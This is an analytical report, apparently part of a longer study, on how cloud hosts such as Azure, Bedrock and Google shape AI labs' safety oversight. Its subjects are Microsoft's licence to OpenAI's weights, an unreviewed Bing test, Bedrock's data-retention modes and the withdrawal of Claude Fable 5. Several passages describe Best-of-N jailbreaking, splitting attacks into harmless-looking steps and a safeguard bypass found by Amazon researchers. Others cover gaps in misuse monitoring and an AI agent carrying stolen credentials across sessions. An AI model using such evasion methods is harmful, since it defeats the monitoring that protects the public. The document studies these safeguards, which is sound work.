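| If OpenAI reaches AGI | Microsoft's rights end | Rights to models continue, with "appropriate safety guardrails" | Not mentioned |

### Why a licence differs from hosting

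A host needs a copy of a model's weights to answer customers' requests. Microsoft's licence also allows it to make new products from OpenAI's weights. In October 2025, Microsoft said it had kept its rights to the models' weights and architecture, and to the code for running and fine-tuning them.

The fine-tuning code could let Microsoft change a model's trained refusals. If Microsoft wanted a security assistant that refused fewer requests, it could only turn off its own filter as a host. A licence to the weights and the fine-tuning code would also let it train the model further on examples of the answers it wanted and release the result under its own name. OpenAI's Daybreak tests suggest that such training would make a much larger difference than removing safeguards outside the model.

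There is no public evidence that Microsoft has used its licence to weaken a model's refusals. The contract may forbid doing so or require OpenAI's approval. But Microsoft would have the technical means to do it, so OpenAI has to rely on the contract and on whatever joint procedures the two companies follow.

It is also unclear what rights Microsoft has to a model that OpenAI considers too risky to release. The October agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft's definition of research included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Microsoft might have rights to that model, but research access would not necessarily allow it to sell the model. In April 2026, Microsoft mentioned only "models and products", so it may no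 longer have the research rights.

OpenAI couldn't switch off a Microsoft product it objected to, because the product would run on Microsoft's servers. It could complain, refuse to help with future work or go to court. The companies haven't said whether OpenAI can suspend or end the licence for safety reasons. If it can't, its objections would have little force until the licence expires in 2032.

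### How the Deployment Safety Board was meant to work

In 2021, before any law or public commitment required it, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint procedure for reviewing releases, run by their Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) described the procedure in a paper for that year's UK AI Safety Summit.

Microsoft and OpenAI first agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before either company used it in a later product. Staff then documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including the results of adversarial testing and, in some cases, outside evaluations. The joint safety board reviewed these documents and looked for capabilities that nobody had identified. By October 2023, it had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

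Microsoft also ran its own safety review of each finished product. For Bing Chat, the chatbot it added to its search engine in February 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI tested the underlying model together. Microsoft then tested the application, wrote the model's standing instructions, added filters and limited the length of conversations.

The two stages make sense because a model can behave differently once a company has added instructions and a search engine to it. But Microsoft's description of the board leaves out how its members reached decisions and whether OpenAI could block a Microsoft product. OpenAI had a veto over Microsoft's releases if the board needed both companies' agreement, but could do little more than object if the board only gave advice.

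### The early GPT-4 in Bing

The best-known test of this procedure became public in June 2024, when Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported on a group of current and former OpenAI employees who accused the company of recklessness. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and left in April 2024.

Kokotajlo told Roose (2024) that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft didn't get the safety board's approval first. According to him, the board learned of the tests through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

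Microsoft at first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the tests in India hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. The NZ Herald republished the article with this denial.

After the *Times* published the article, Microsoft reversed its position. Shaw said that "after more research" the company had found that Bing did run "a small flight", a limited test on real users that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. He confirmed that the board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand but said it approved the test later.

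Microsoft therefore confirmed the most important parts of Kokotajlo's account, that the test took place and that the board hadn't approved it first. His claims about how the board learned of the test and how it responded are still second-hand, though the later approval is consistent with them.

Microsoft had already written that the companies set up the board's processes in 2021, so some form of joint review was in place when the test began. Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" might suggest that the board itself didn't exist in 2022, but that wouldn't mean that Microsoft had no rule to break. Microsoft may have thought that a small test didn't count as a release, although it didn't say so in either statement that Roose quoted.

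The test seems to have been small, but users had already noticed problems with Bing's chatbot. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates the public testing to November 2022 and reports that the chatbot was misbehaving then. Fortune (2023) reports that it told a user in India, "You are alone and powerless." It isn't clear whether the early GPT-4 or another model wrote these replies.

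Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, defended public testing after the released chatbot had a disturbing conversation with Roose. He said such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This is a reasonable argument for testing a chatbot with real users, but not for starting before the review. The board could have approved a small trial and set conditions for ending it.

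OpenAI also warned Microsoft that putting the early model into Bing could produce inaccurate or bizarre answers, but Microsoft released the chatbot to the public anyway, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

The India test provides stronger evidence than this warning does that a cloud company can weaken a lab's safety procedures. OpenAI's warning may have been advice that Microsoft was free to reject, and Microsoft says the joint review approved the launch. In India, Microsoft skipped a review that the two companies had designed together. It could do so because it already had the model and could add it to Bing without further action by OpenAI.

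But OpenAI shares some of the blame. If Kokotajlo is right, the joint board learned about the test and let Microsoft continue, so OpenAI either lacked the power to stop Microsoft or didn't use it. Kokotajlo complained that the safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down, which is a criticism of both companies.

Microsoft's mistaken denial also points to a weakness in the procedure. If Shaw, Microsoft's spokesman, made an honest mistake, he couldn't easily find out which model the company had tested on the public. A joint board would have had even more trouble detecting a test that nobody reported to it.

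### Whether the board still exists

It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still meets. Neither company appears to have announced its closure, but Microsoft didn't mention the board when announcing the new terms in October 2025 or April 2026.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's own review process, in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before release to customers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The joint board could still exist alongside this process, perhaps only for Microsoft's products, but there is no public account of what it now reviews.

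OpenAI's internal process is a poor substitute for a joint one. It can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but it doesn't obviously cover a product that Microsoft builds from a model it already has. OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models in "most" internal and external settings. Azure may be an exception, because Microsoft doesn't give OpenAI Azure customers' prompts or outputs.

### Whether selling through several clouds helps OpenAI

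Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud when Microsoft agreed to the April 2026 amendment. With more places to sell its models, OpenAI should depend less on Microsoft. If Microsoft handled safety badly, OpenAI could encourage customers to buy elsewhere, and Microsoft would lose business.

This probably gives OpenAI more bargaining power over future deals than over the existing licence. Microsoft keeps its rights through 2032 however many other clouds OpenAI uses. When OpenAI announced new funding and partners after the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft published a joint statement saying that the announcements did not change the agreement's terms. OpenAI also can't easily punish Microsoft by giving it new products late, because the 2026 amendment requires OpenAI to ship new products first on Azure unless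 Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to.

OpenAI still depends on Microsoft in other ways. In October 2025, it committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft held about 27% of the company. OpenAI will also share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft has more alternatives, since it sells Claude and is now allowed to develop AGI without OpenAI.

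OpenAI has more freedom to set conditions with a new host than with Microsoft. Customers who want its Daybreak cybersecurity models on Amazon Bedrock must enrol with OpenAI, but OpenAI has no stated role in approving exceptions to the filters on Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI may have learned from its experience with Microsoft, or it may have had a stronger bargaining position with Amazon. The products may also explain the difference, because Daybreak covers much more dangerous work than Azure's general filter.

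Each new host also makes its own decisions. Google can log and review the use of OpenAI's most capable models under Google's rules, while Amazon does not share Bedrock prompts with OpenAI. To investigate the same kind of misuse on all three clouds, OpenAI would have to deal with each company separately. A customer turned away by one host could also try another.

The end of exclusivity could eventually have a larger effect. PPC Land notes that OpenAI can now grant other cloud providers rights comparable to Microsoft's. If OpenAI let Amazon or Google build their own products from its weights, the problem it had with Bing would arise at more than one company. The amendment permits such licences but doesn't show that OpenAI has granted any.

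Offering its models on more clouds therefore seems to help OpenAI commercially without giving it much more control over what Microsoft builds. Doing so could improve safety if OpenAI used its stronger bargaining position to demand access to abuse reports, a right to suspend dangerous uses and a binding review of new products. But if it accepted weak conditions to reach more customers, it would only add more companies whose decisions it can't control.

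## Amazon Bedrock and the dispute over who may see Claude Fable 5 traffic

Amazon built Bedrock so that labs could sell models there without seeing what customers did with them. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and outputs for its most capable models be stored for 30 days on every platform, including Bedrock. Over the next six months, Amazon and Anthropic repeatedly changed the rules on who keeps this text and who may read it.

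### Accounts the lab cannot enter

AWS divides its cloud into Regions, each a group of data centres in one area. In every Region that offers Bedrock, the Bedrock team owns one "Model Deployment Account" for each lab, according to AWS's *Data protection*. After a lab delivers a model, AWS copies the lab's software for running and training it into that account. The lab has no access to the account, so it can't see the logs, the prompts or the answers.

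For a law firm that drafts contracts with Claude, this means that Anthropic can't train on the drafts, its employees can't read them, and a hacker who breaks into Anthropic can't steal them. Before Fable 5, Amazon didn't keep the drafts either. In early June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* still described fully automated monitoring, in which AWS stored no text and no employee read any. Classifiers labelled prompts and outputs by type of harm, and AWS used the results to look for repeated violations. If it suspected a violation, it could ask the customer for an explanation and suspend those who didn't cooperate.

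AWS could share the classifiers' results with Anthropic, but not the text they had classified. If Anthropic had learned that a Bedrock customer triggered the malware classifier 40 times in a week, it could not have told whether students were working through a security course or a criminal had found a working jailbreak. If the classifiers had missed an attack, Anthropic would not have known about it, and AWS would have had no text to review.

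### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic calls its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, "Covered Models", along with any future models of similar ability that it adds to the category. From 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic required 30-day data retention for these models on every platform. The rule mainly affected businesses with zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already stored text from its consumer apps.

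Customers could avoid the rule by using a less capable model. In July, AWS offered Claude Opus 5 on Bedrock with zero data retention on by default (AWS, 2026).

To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, customers had to switch to a mode called provider_data_share. In its launch post, AWS said this mode let it keep customers' data and share that data with labs, and that Anthropic also required human review. AWS warned that once customers opted in, their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

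On the same day, AWS published a shorter notice telling customers that Bedrock kept their data within AWS infrastructure. Anthropic also told Bedrock customers that retained data would stay in AWS. Customers could not tell from the three statements where their prompts would go.

### Why Anthropic wanted a record

Some misuse can be detected only by comparing many requests. One of Anthropic's examples is Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. The version that works may look harmless, but the failed attempts before it would reveal the attack.

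Espionage and data extortion can be harder to spot because an attacker can split the work into small jobs that each look like ordinary administration, such as writing a script that lists the files on a server. In September 2026, Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

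The attacker may also be using someone else's account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports cases in which criminals misused stolen business credentials. When a thief uses a bank's access key, the requests appear to come from the bank, and they stand out only when someone compares them with the bank's normal use. Anthropic also wants to detect agents that act destructively without anyone telling them to.

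These examples don't all justify storing the same amount of text. Classifiers would probably flag many of the failed attempts in a Best-of-N attack, so storing only flagged requests might be enough to reveal it. An espionage campaign that uses harmless-looking requests is a better reason to store everything. The September case shows that attackers spread their work across sessions, but it doesn't show how often a 30-day record catches something that other methods would miss. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has argued for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" without explaining why it chose 30 days.

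Anthropic predicted in a report that customers used to zero data retention would dislike the policy and that its business could suffer, especially if competitors didn't adopt similar rules, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. This prediction makes a hidden commercial motive less likely.

### What customers and security specialists objected to

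Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that Bedrock was valuable only because it was a neutral party between companies and labs. Without that neutrality, he wrote, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features.

His main legal objection was that Anthropic would become a "sub-processor", a company that handles personal data for the customer's supplier. A European company would then have to amend its data-processing agreements, update its list of sub-processors and reconsider its legal basis for each use of the model. He also worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies, even data stored abroad.

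Other users described similar problems in Reddit comments collected in InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. One in Germany called the change a deal breaker. Another, who worked with health data, used Bedrock because their company had a business associate agreement with AWS. US law requires this contract before a supplier may handle patients' records, and the user didn't know whether Anthropic would sign one for data from Bedrock. A third commenter pointed out that storing text for safety checks is different from training on it, but accepted that healthcare and finance companies had a legitimate concern.

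Farris was most critical of how AWS introduced the change. AWS launched the setting with the models, without warning security teams. A single command could turn on sharing for a whole account, so anyone with a suitable key could change the company's data policy before its security team knew the feature existed. AWS also recorded the command in a different log from most Bedrock activity, so existing monitoring tools might miss it. AWS offered a policy that let a company block the setting everywhere, but according to Farris it hadn't published the instructions when the models launched.

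Most of the complaints about the launch seem fair, since AWS could have announced the setting in advance without weakening Anthropic's safeguards. The CLOUD Act objection is less straightforward, because Amazon is also an American company and US authorities could already demand data from it. But before Fable 5, Amazon had almost no text from Bedrock to hand over, so the greater legal risk came from storing the text at all, whichever company held it.

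### Whether Anthropic received any data

AWS seems to have replaced provider_data_share with aws_review in August 2026. At the end of July, AWS's *PutAccountDataRetention*, a technical reference for the setting, still listed provider_data_share as a valid mode but not aws_review. When Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, AWS required aws_review, under which AWS stores the text and Amazon's own employees do the human review.

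AWS changed its contract around the same time. ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms* (2026), which tracks changes to the terms, recorded on 2 September that AWS had deleted a sentence about transferring customers' content and metadata to Anthropic for abuse detection. ConductAtlas still tells customers that opting in allows AWS to send their content to Anthropic, but this appears to be out of date because the opt-in AWS now requires is for review by AWS.

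AWS says in its current rules that it does not share content with labs "today". It calls provider_data_share a "legacy" mode, and customers who leave it on give AWS a permission it does not use. AWS doesn't say whether it used the permission earlier. Fable 5 was available under the old rules from 9 to 12 June, when an export-control order took it offline, and again from 1 July until AWS introduced aws_review.

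The evidence is mixed on whether AWS shared Fable 5 prompts and outputs with Anthropic. In June, AWS stated in its technical documentation that it did, and its contract allowed the transfer. But Anthropic had been telling Bedrock customers since June that the retained data stayed in AWS. In August, AWS was promising that Bedrock "never shares your data with model providers", though it may still have required permission to share data for Fable 5. Bedrock also still lacks the human review that Anthropic requires for its cybersecurity programme, so AWS may never have built a way for Anthropic's staff to read the prompts and outputs.

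In June, Farris suggested a way both companies could be right. The text might sit in Amazon's storage while Anthropic's classifiers and a few approved reviewers read it there. AWS could call that sharing and Anthropic could say the data stayed in AWS, but AWS's warning about data leaving its boundary would have been misleading.

AWS therefore probably did not routinely send copies of prompts to Anthropic, but Anthropic's reviewers may have read some flagged text inside AWS that summer. No public source confirms that AWS shared anything, and neither company appears to have ruled it out for that period. Customers who opted in during those months gave AWS permission to share their data, and they would have to ask AWS whether it did.

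Moving the review to AWS answered some of the June objections. Anthropic no longer needs to act as a sub-processor for the stored text, and a hospital may be able to rely on its existing agreement with AWS. But a customer that chose Bedrock because nobody stored its prompts still has to accept 30 days of storage and possible review by Amazon employees.

### How Bedrock decides whether to run a request

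Bedrock compares two settings before it runs a request. The customer's mode determines how much retention and review the customer permits, and the model's list of allowed modes determines how much the model requires. AWS ranks the modes from least to most permissive:

none < default < aws_review < provider_data_share

The mode "none" means ZDR, while "default" applies the model's normal retention policy. A customer can set a mode for a whole account or for one project within it. Bedrock uses the project's mode if there is one, otherwise the account's mode, and if neither is set, the model's default.

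Fable 5 accepts only two of the four modes, aws_review and provider_data_share. Opus 4.8 accepts all four, and AWS stores nothing from a model that accepts "none", even if the customer permits storage.

| Mode in effect | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| none | Bedrock returns an error | Runs, and AWS stores nothing |
| default | Bedrock returns an error | Runs, and AWS stores nothing |
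| aws_review | Runs, and AWS stores the text for up to 30 days | Runs, and AWS stores nothing |
| provider_data_share | Runs, with the same storage as under aws_review | Runs, and AWS stores nothing |

Suppose a drug company sets its account to "none" but creates a project for one research team and sets that project to aws_review. The team can use Fable 5 in that project, and AWS stores what the team sends. If a colleague in another project tries Fable 5, Bedrock returns an error. Both can use Opus 4.8, and AWS stores nothing from either. If AWS approves the company for ZDR on Fable 5, it adds "none" to the model's list for that account, and the colleague's request also goes through.

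Project settings work on only one of Bedrock's two access points. A company that uses the other has to change the mode for its whole account in that Region. Anyone with permission to call Fable 5 can then do so, but the change doesn't expose the company's Opus traffic.

Customers must also set the mode separately in each Region. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes one request that worked through a Region in Virginia and another, sent from Tokyo, that failed with a message that "default" was not available for the model. The tester couldn't identify the cause. A likely explanation is that the tester had set the mode in Virginia but not in Tokyo.

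AWS's June documentation gave different rules for Opus 4.8. It listed only "default" and provider_data_share as allowed modes and said that AWS kept the model's data. Taken literally, these rules would have prevented customers with ZDR from using Opus 4.8. AWS said at the time that it had changed nothing for older models, so the entry was probably a mistake.

According to the June documentation, if Fable 5's classifiers block a request and the customer's application sends it to Opus 4.8, Opus's rules apply to the second attempt. This limits what retention can reveal, because AWS may have a record of the blocked Fable 5 request, but nobody keeps Opus's answer.

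### Storage in the customer's own account

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, the same day as Fable 5.1. It says it worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including members of a security group for the largest US banks. Many accepted the reason for keeping records but couldn't let Anthropic's employees read privileged legal documents or confidential drug-safety reports, which their own staff were already cleared to read.

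EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. AWS limits this arrangement to "internal use" and says it ends on 31 December 2026. A software company that builds Fable 5 into a product for its customers might therefore not be able to use ZDR for that product.

On 23 November, Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers in a public beta. It covers Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. On Bedrock, it works in four steps:

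1. The customer provides storage in its own AWS account, holds the encryption keys and decides who can open the files.
2. Bedrock answers requests as usual and transfers the prompts and outputs to that storage. AWS then deletes its temporary copies.
3. AWS runs Anthropic's monitoring software on the stored text. The software looks for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or signs that someone has stolen a key.
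4. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team.

A Safety Case lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the relevant conversations, but contains no prompts or answers. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reads the conversations and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic receives an alert and some monitoring data but can't read the conversations.

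Customers still have to keep the text for 30 days and pay to store it, so "zero data retention" now means only that Anthropic and AWS keep no copies.

EFS seems well suited to dealing with stolen keys. If a thief used a bank's key to build malware in many small steps overnight, the bank's security team would get an alert, see that its own staff weren't responsible and cancel the key. The bank can do this faster than an Amazon reviewer, who would first have to ask whether the activity was legitimate. But the bank needs enough staff to check the alerts, including the false ones.

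The system is weaker when the customer itself misuses the model. The customer reviews its own conversations and could report that a real attack was harmless. Anthropic would know that the software had raised an alert, but couldn't check the customer's report against the conversation. Eligibility rules probably reduce this risk, since a bank is less likely than an unknown company to use Claude for extortion.

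Separate storage could also make some attacks harder to detect. Anthropic justified retention partly by the need to connect activity across accounts. If an attacker uses stolen keys from five companies, each company holds only its own part of the evidence. Anthropic could compare the alerts, but only if the software had flagged activity at some of the five companies. An attacker could also space out the requests, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long a period the software examines at once.

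The interim ZDR created a larger gap because, from September, eligible customers could use Fable 5 without anyone keeping a record, which Anthropic had said in June was necessary for detection. Thieves can steal large businesses' keys, even if the businesses themselves may be unlikely to attack anyone. Anthropic evidently considered this risk acceptable for a few months, perhaps because its classifiers still checked each request.

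### How Bedrock treats OpenAI's models

AWS stores less text from OpenAI's models than from Fable 5. The November version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that for all OpenAI models except the gpt-oss family, AWS stores only the requests its classifiers flag.

| | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | OpenAI's models (except gpt-oss) | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text AWS stores | All, for up to 30 days | Flagged requests, for up to 30 days | None by default |
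| Human review | Possible for flagged text, by AWS | None described | None |
| Who can get ZDR | Customers eligible for EFS | Eligible customers who ask AWS | Everyone, by default |
| Text shared with the lab | No | No | No |

After AWS stores the flagged OpenAI requests, its automated systems check them. These checks could reveal a Best-of-N attack if the classifiers caught enough of the failed prompts. They are less likely to reveal a campaign in which each request looks harmless, because AWS would not have stored any of those requests.

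OpenAI's models don't obviously need less monitoring than Anthropic's. By December 2026, OpenAI was offering GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock, and GPT-6 Cyber for approved customers. It said JPMorgan Chase uses its cybersecurity models there to test the bank's defences. A bank that couldn't accept Anthropic's retention rule could therefore have used a very capable OpenAI model on the same service. AWS doesn't say whether OpenAI asked for the lighter rule or AWS chose it.

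OpenAI also competed with Anthropic on privacy outside Bedrock. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced its own version of ZDR in August 2026. The Stack describes a policy from the same month that lets OpenAI's customers keep data on their own infrastructure, much as EFS does. Metz adds that OpenAI is testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while it processes them. This would give OpenAI's direct customers a protection from OpenAI that Bedrock customers already get from the deployment accounts.

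Objections from Anthropic's own customers probably led it to start work on EFS, and OpenAI's offer may have made that work more urgent. Anthropic announced EFS less than a month after OpenAI's policy, but Bloomberg reported in August that Anthropic was already developing such a system, and Anthropic could hardly have worked with more than 100 customers to design one in a few weeks.

### Who gained control

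| Arrangement on Bedrock | Who keeps the text | Who may read it | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | |
| provider_data_share, from June | Probably AWS | Anthropic, if it used the permission | Anthropic |
| aws_review, by 1 September | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Interim ZDR, from September | Nobody | Nobody | Eligible customers |
| EFS, from 23 November | The customer | The customer | Eligible customers |

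Anthropic decides whether a Claude model needs a record, and AWS enforces that decision by refusing requests from customers who haven't agreed. In October, AWS still left ZDR eligibility for Claude to Anthropic. By late November, AWS was telling customers to ask it whether they qualified for EFS, but it still said it coordinated ZDR decisions with Anthropic, so Anthropic probably still has a say in who qualifies.

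Anthropic can see much less than it asked for in June. Under aws_review, Amazon's reviewers might find a new jailbreak before Anthropic knows about it, and AWS has published no duty to report it. AWS has also removed from its description of abuse detection the statement that it may share classifier results with labs. If AWS has stopped sharing them, Anthropic may know less about ordinary Fable 5 customers on Bedrock than about EFS customers, whose alerts it receives.

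Neither company has explained why the mode changed. If AWS refused to hand over text that Anthropic wanted to read, this would be a good example of a cloud provider acting as a check on a lab. AWS had a reason to refuse, because many customers chose Bedrock for its promise to keep labs from seeing their data. But Anthropic had said since June that the data would stay in AWS, so it may have been content to let Amazon do the review. AWS (2026) describes EFS as built in partnership with Anthropic, which suggests the two were cooperating by September at the latest.

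Customers who don't qualify for EFS gained the least. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), which describes Fable 5.2's arrival on Bedrock in November, quotes Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout advising customers to consider independent assurance when one provider supplies both the infrastructure and the security controls. Under aws_review, AWS runs the model, stores the text and reviews it, so a small company has to trust AWS to follow its own rules. An EFS customer can at least check its own access logs to see who has opened its files.

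On 2 December, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) gave customers further control by announcing that regulated businesses could run Claude inside their own data centres, on infrastructure AWS calls AI Factories. If Anthropic offers Covered Models this way, its monitoring software would have to run in a building the customer controls, and Anthropic would need a way to check that nobody had switched it off.

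## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 from every cloud in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could switch off its own servers, but only the cloud providers could switch off the machines that ran the model on Amazon's Bedrock and Google's managed service. Amazon had reportedly also given the government the warning that led to the order.

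### The release and the warning

Customers could get Fable 5 directly from Anthropic, through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary. Anthropic tested the model's safeguards before the release with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that nobody objected.

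Amazon's researchers then found a way past some of the safeguards. Anthropic has confirmed that this let them use Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to get code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction of the events for Fortune (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

Unnamed sources give differing accounts of how the warning reached the government. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. Axios' sources said Amazon called officials that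 night to share the researchers' report. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

These accounts could all be partly true, but it matters whether Amazon volunteered the warning or was answering a question. In its only public statement, Amazon said that governments often seek its advice on security risks because it is a leading cloud provider, and that it doesn't share the details.

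Other companies may have raised concerns too. Axios, again citing unnamed sources, reports that at least five contacted senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it doesn't name the companies or describe what they said. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* adds that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, responded by calling a meeting of top White House officials.

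According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had angered officials by adding about 50 organisations to the list due to receive its Mythos model, after the government had approved 111. Amazon's finding may therefore have given the government an opportunity to impose controls that some officials already wanted.

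### The order of 12 June

The government asked Anthropic to withdraw the models before ordering it to, but the two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1pm Eastern Time, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and didn't explain the threat.

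Anthropic says it received the formal directive at 5:21pm. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the directive, which covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. It required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to a copy that Bloomberg News obtained.

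The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, because export law can treat giving them access to controlled technology as an export (a "deemed export"). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

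The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic suspended everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Cloud providers probably couldn't have checked it either. AWS knows which company holds an account, but not the nationality of every employee who uses that company's software.

### Who switched the model off

Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50pm Eastern Time, according to a copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26pm, AWS told customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all Regions, according to a copy of its notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Axios reports that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10pm.

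AWS notified customers about four hours after the directive, but only 36 minutes after Anthropic did. These times only roughly indicate when requests stopped working, but they suggest that AWS caused little of the delay. Anthropic spent part of the day arguing with officials that the finding was minor.

AWS had published a commitment not to retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027 and to give at least six months' notice. Customers who had planned around that schedule lost the model three days after its launch. AWS revoked access but didn't mention deleting the weights, so it probably kept a copy that it could serve again.

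Anthropic itself operates Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Microsoft Foundry, so it could stop Fable 5 on both services without help from Amazon or Microsoft. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that both services lost the model at the same time as Bedrock and Copilot. Microsoft doesn't mention the suspension in its launch post for Foundry.

GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in Copilot on 12 June, "following Anthropic's announcement". GitHub had told customers that Anthropic would store their prompts, which suggests that Copilot sent its requests to Anthropic. If so, the model had already stopped working in Copilot when GitHub removed it. Netlify, a web-hosting company, forwards customers' requests to Anthropic, so it had no copy of the model to shut down. At 4:25am on 13 June it posted a notice saying that Anthropic had suspended the model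 and that requests to it were failing, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

Google had to withdraw the version of Claude that it operates itself, but there is no public record of when it did. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), its list of product changes, records Fable 5's arrival on 9 June but not its suspension or return. Google probably complied that night too, because Anthropic said it was removing access for all users and nobody appears to have reported that the model still worked on Google's platform.

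### Whether a host could have refused or delayed

AWS and Google were technically able to keep serving the model. Anthropic has no access to the account in which AWS runs Claude, so it couldn't itself have shut down the Bedrock copy.

Refusing would have been legally dangerous. The Commerce Department addressed its directive to Anthropic, and it isn't clear whether the department also wrote to the cloud providers. But AWS had foreign customers and had launched Fable 5 in Stockholm as well as Virginia. If it had knowingly kept supplying those customers with a controlled model, it might have broken export law itself. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether any of their suppliers could still send requests to a suspended model, so the firm evidently thought a supplier might fail to stop.

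Anthropic may also have had a contractual right to insist on the withdrawal. Its 2024 Bedrock terms gave it the right to make AWS suspend a customer, but they didn't cover withdrawing a whole model. The agreement between the two companies might cover that, but it isn't public.

AWS could more plausibly have delayed than refused. It could have asked to see the directive and waited for its own lawyers to read it, which on a Friday night might have kept the model online for the weekend. It could also have questioned the directive's validity. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that were not designed for publicly available AI systems.

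AWS had little reason to delay, since it sells to the US government and its parent company had reportedly raised the alarm. Its quick compliance is therefore good evidence that a lab and a host can withdraw a model within hours when both face the same legal threat. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a lab withdrew a popular model on its own judgement. The host would lose revenue and disappoint customers without a government order to justify it, and might press for a slower withdrawal.

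Anthropic also decided how far the withdrawal went, cutting off Americans as well as foreigners, and AWS applied that decision on Bedrock. There is no sign that AWS tried to keep serving some American customers, though it might have preferred to.

### Amazon's conflicting roles

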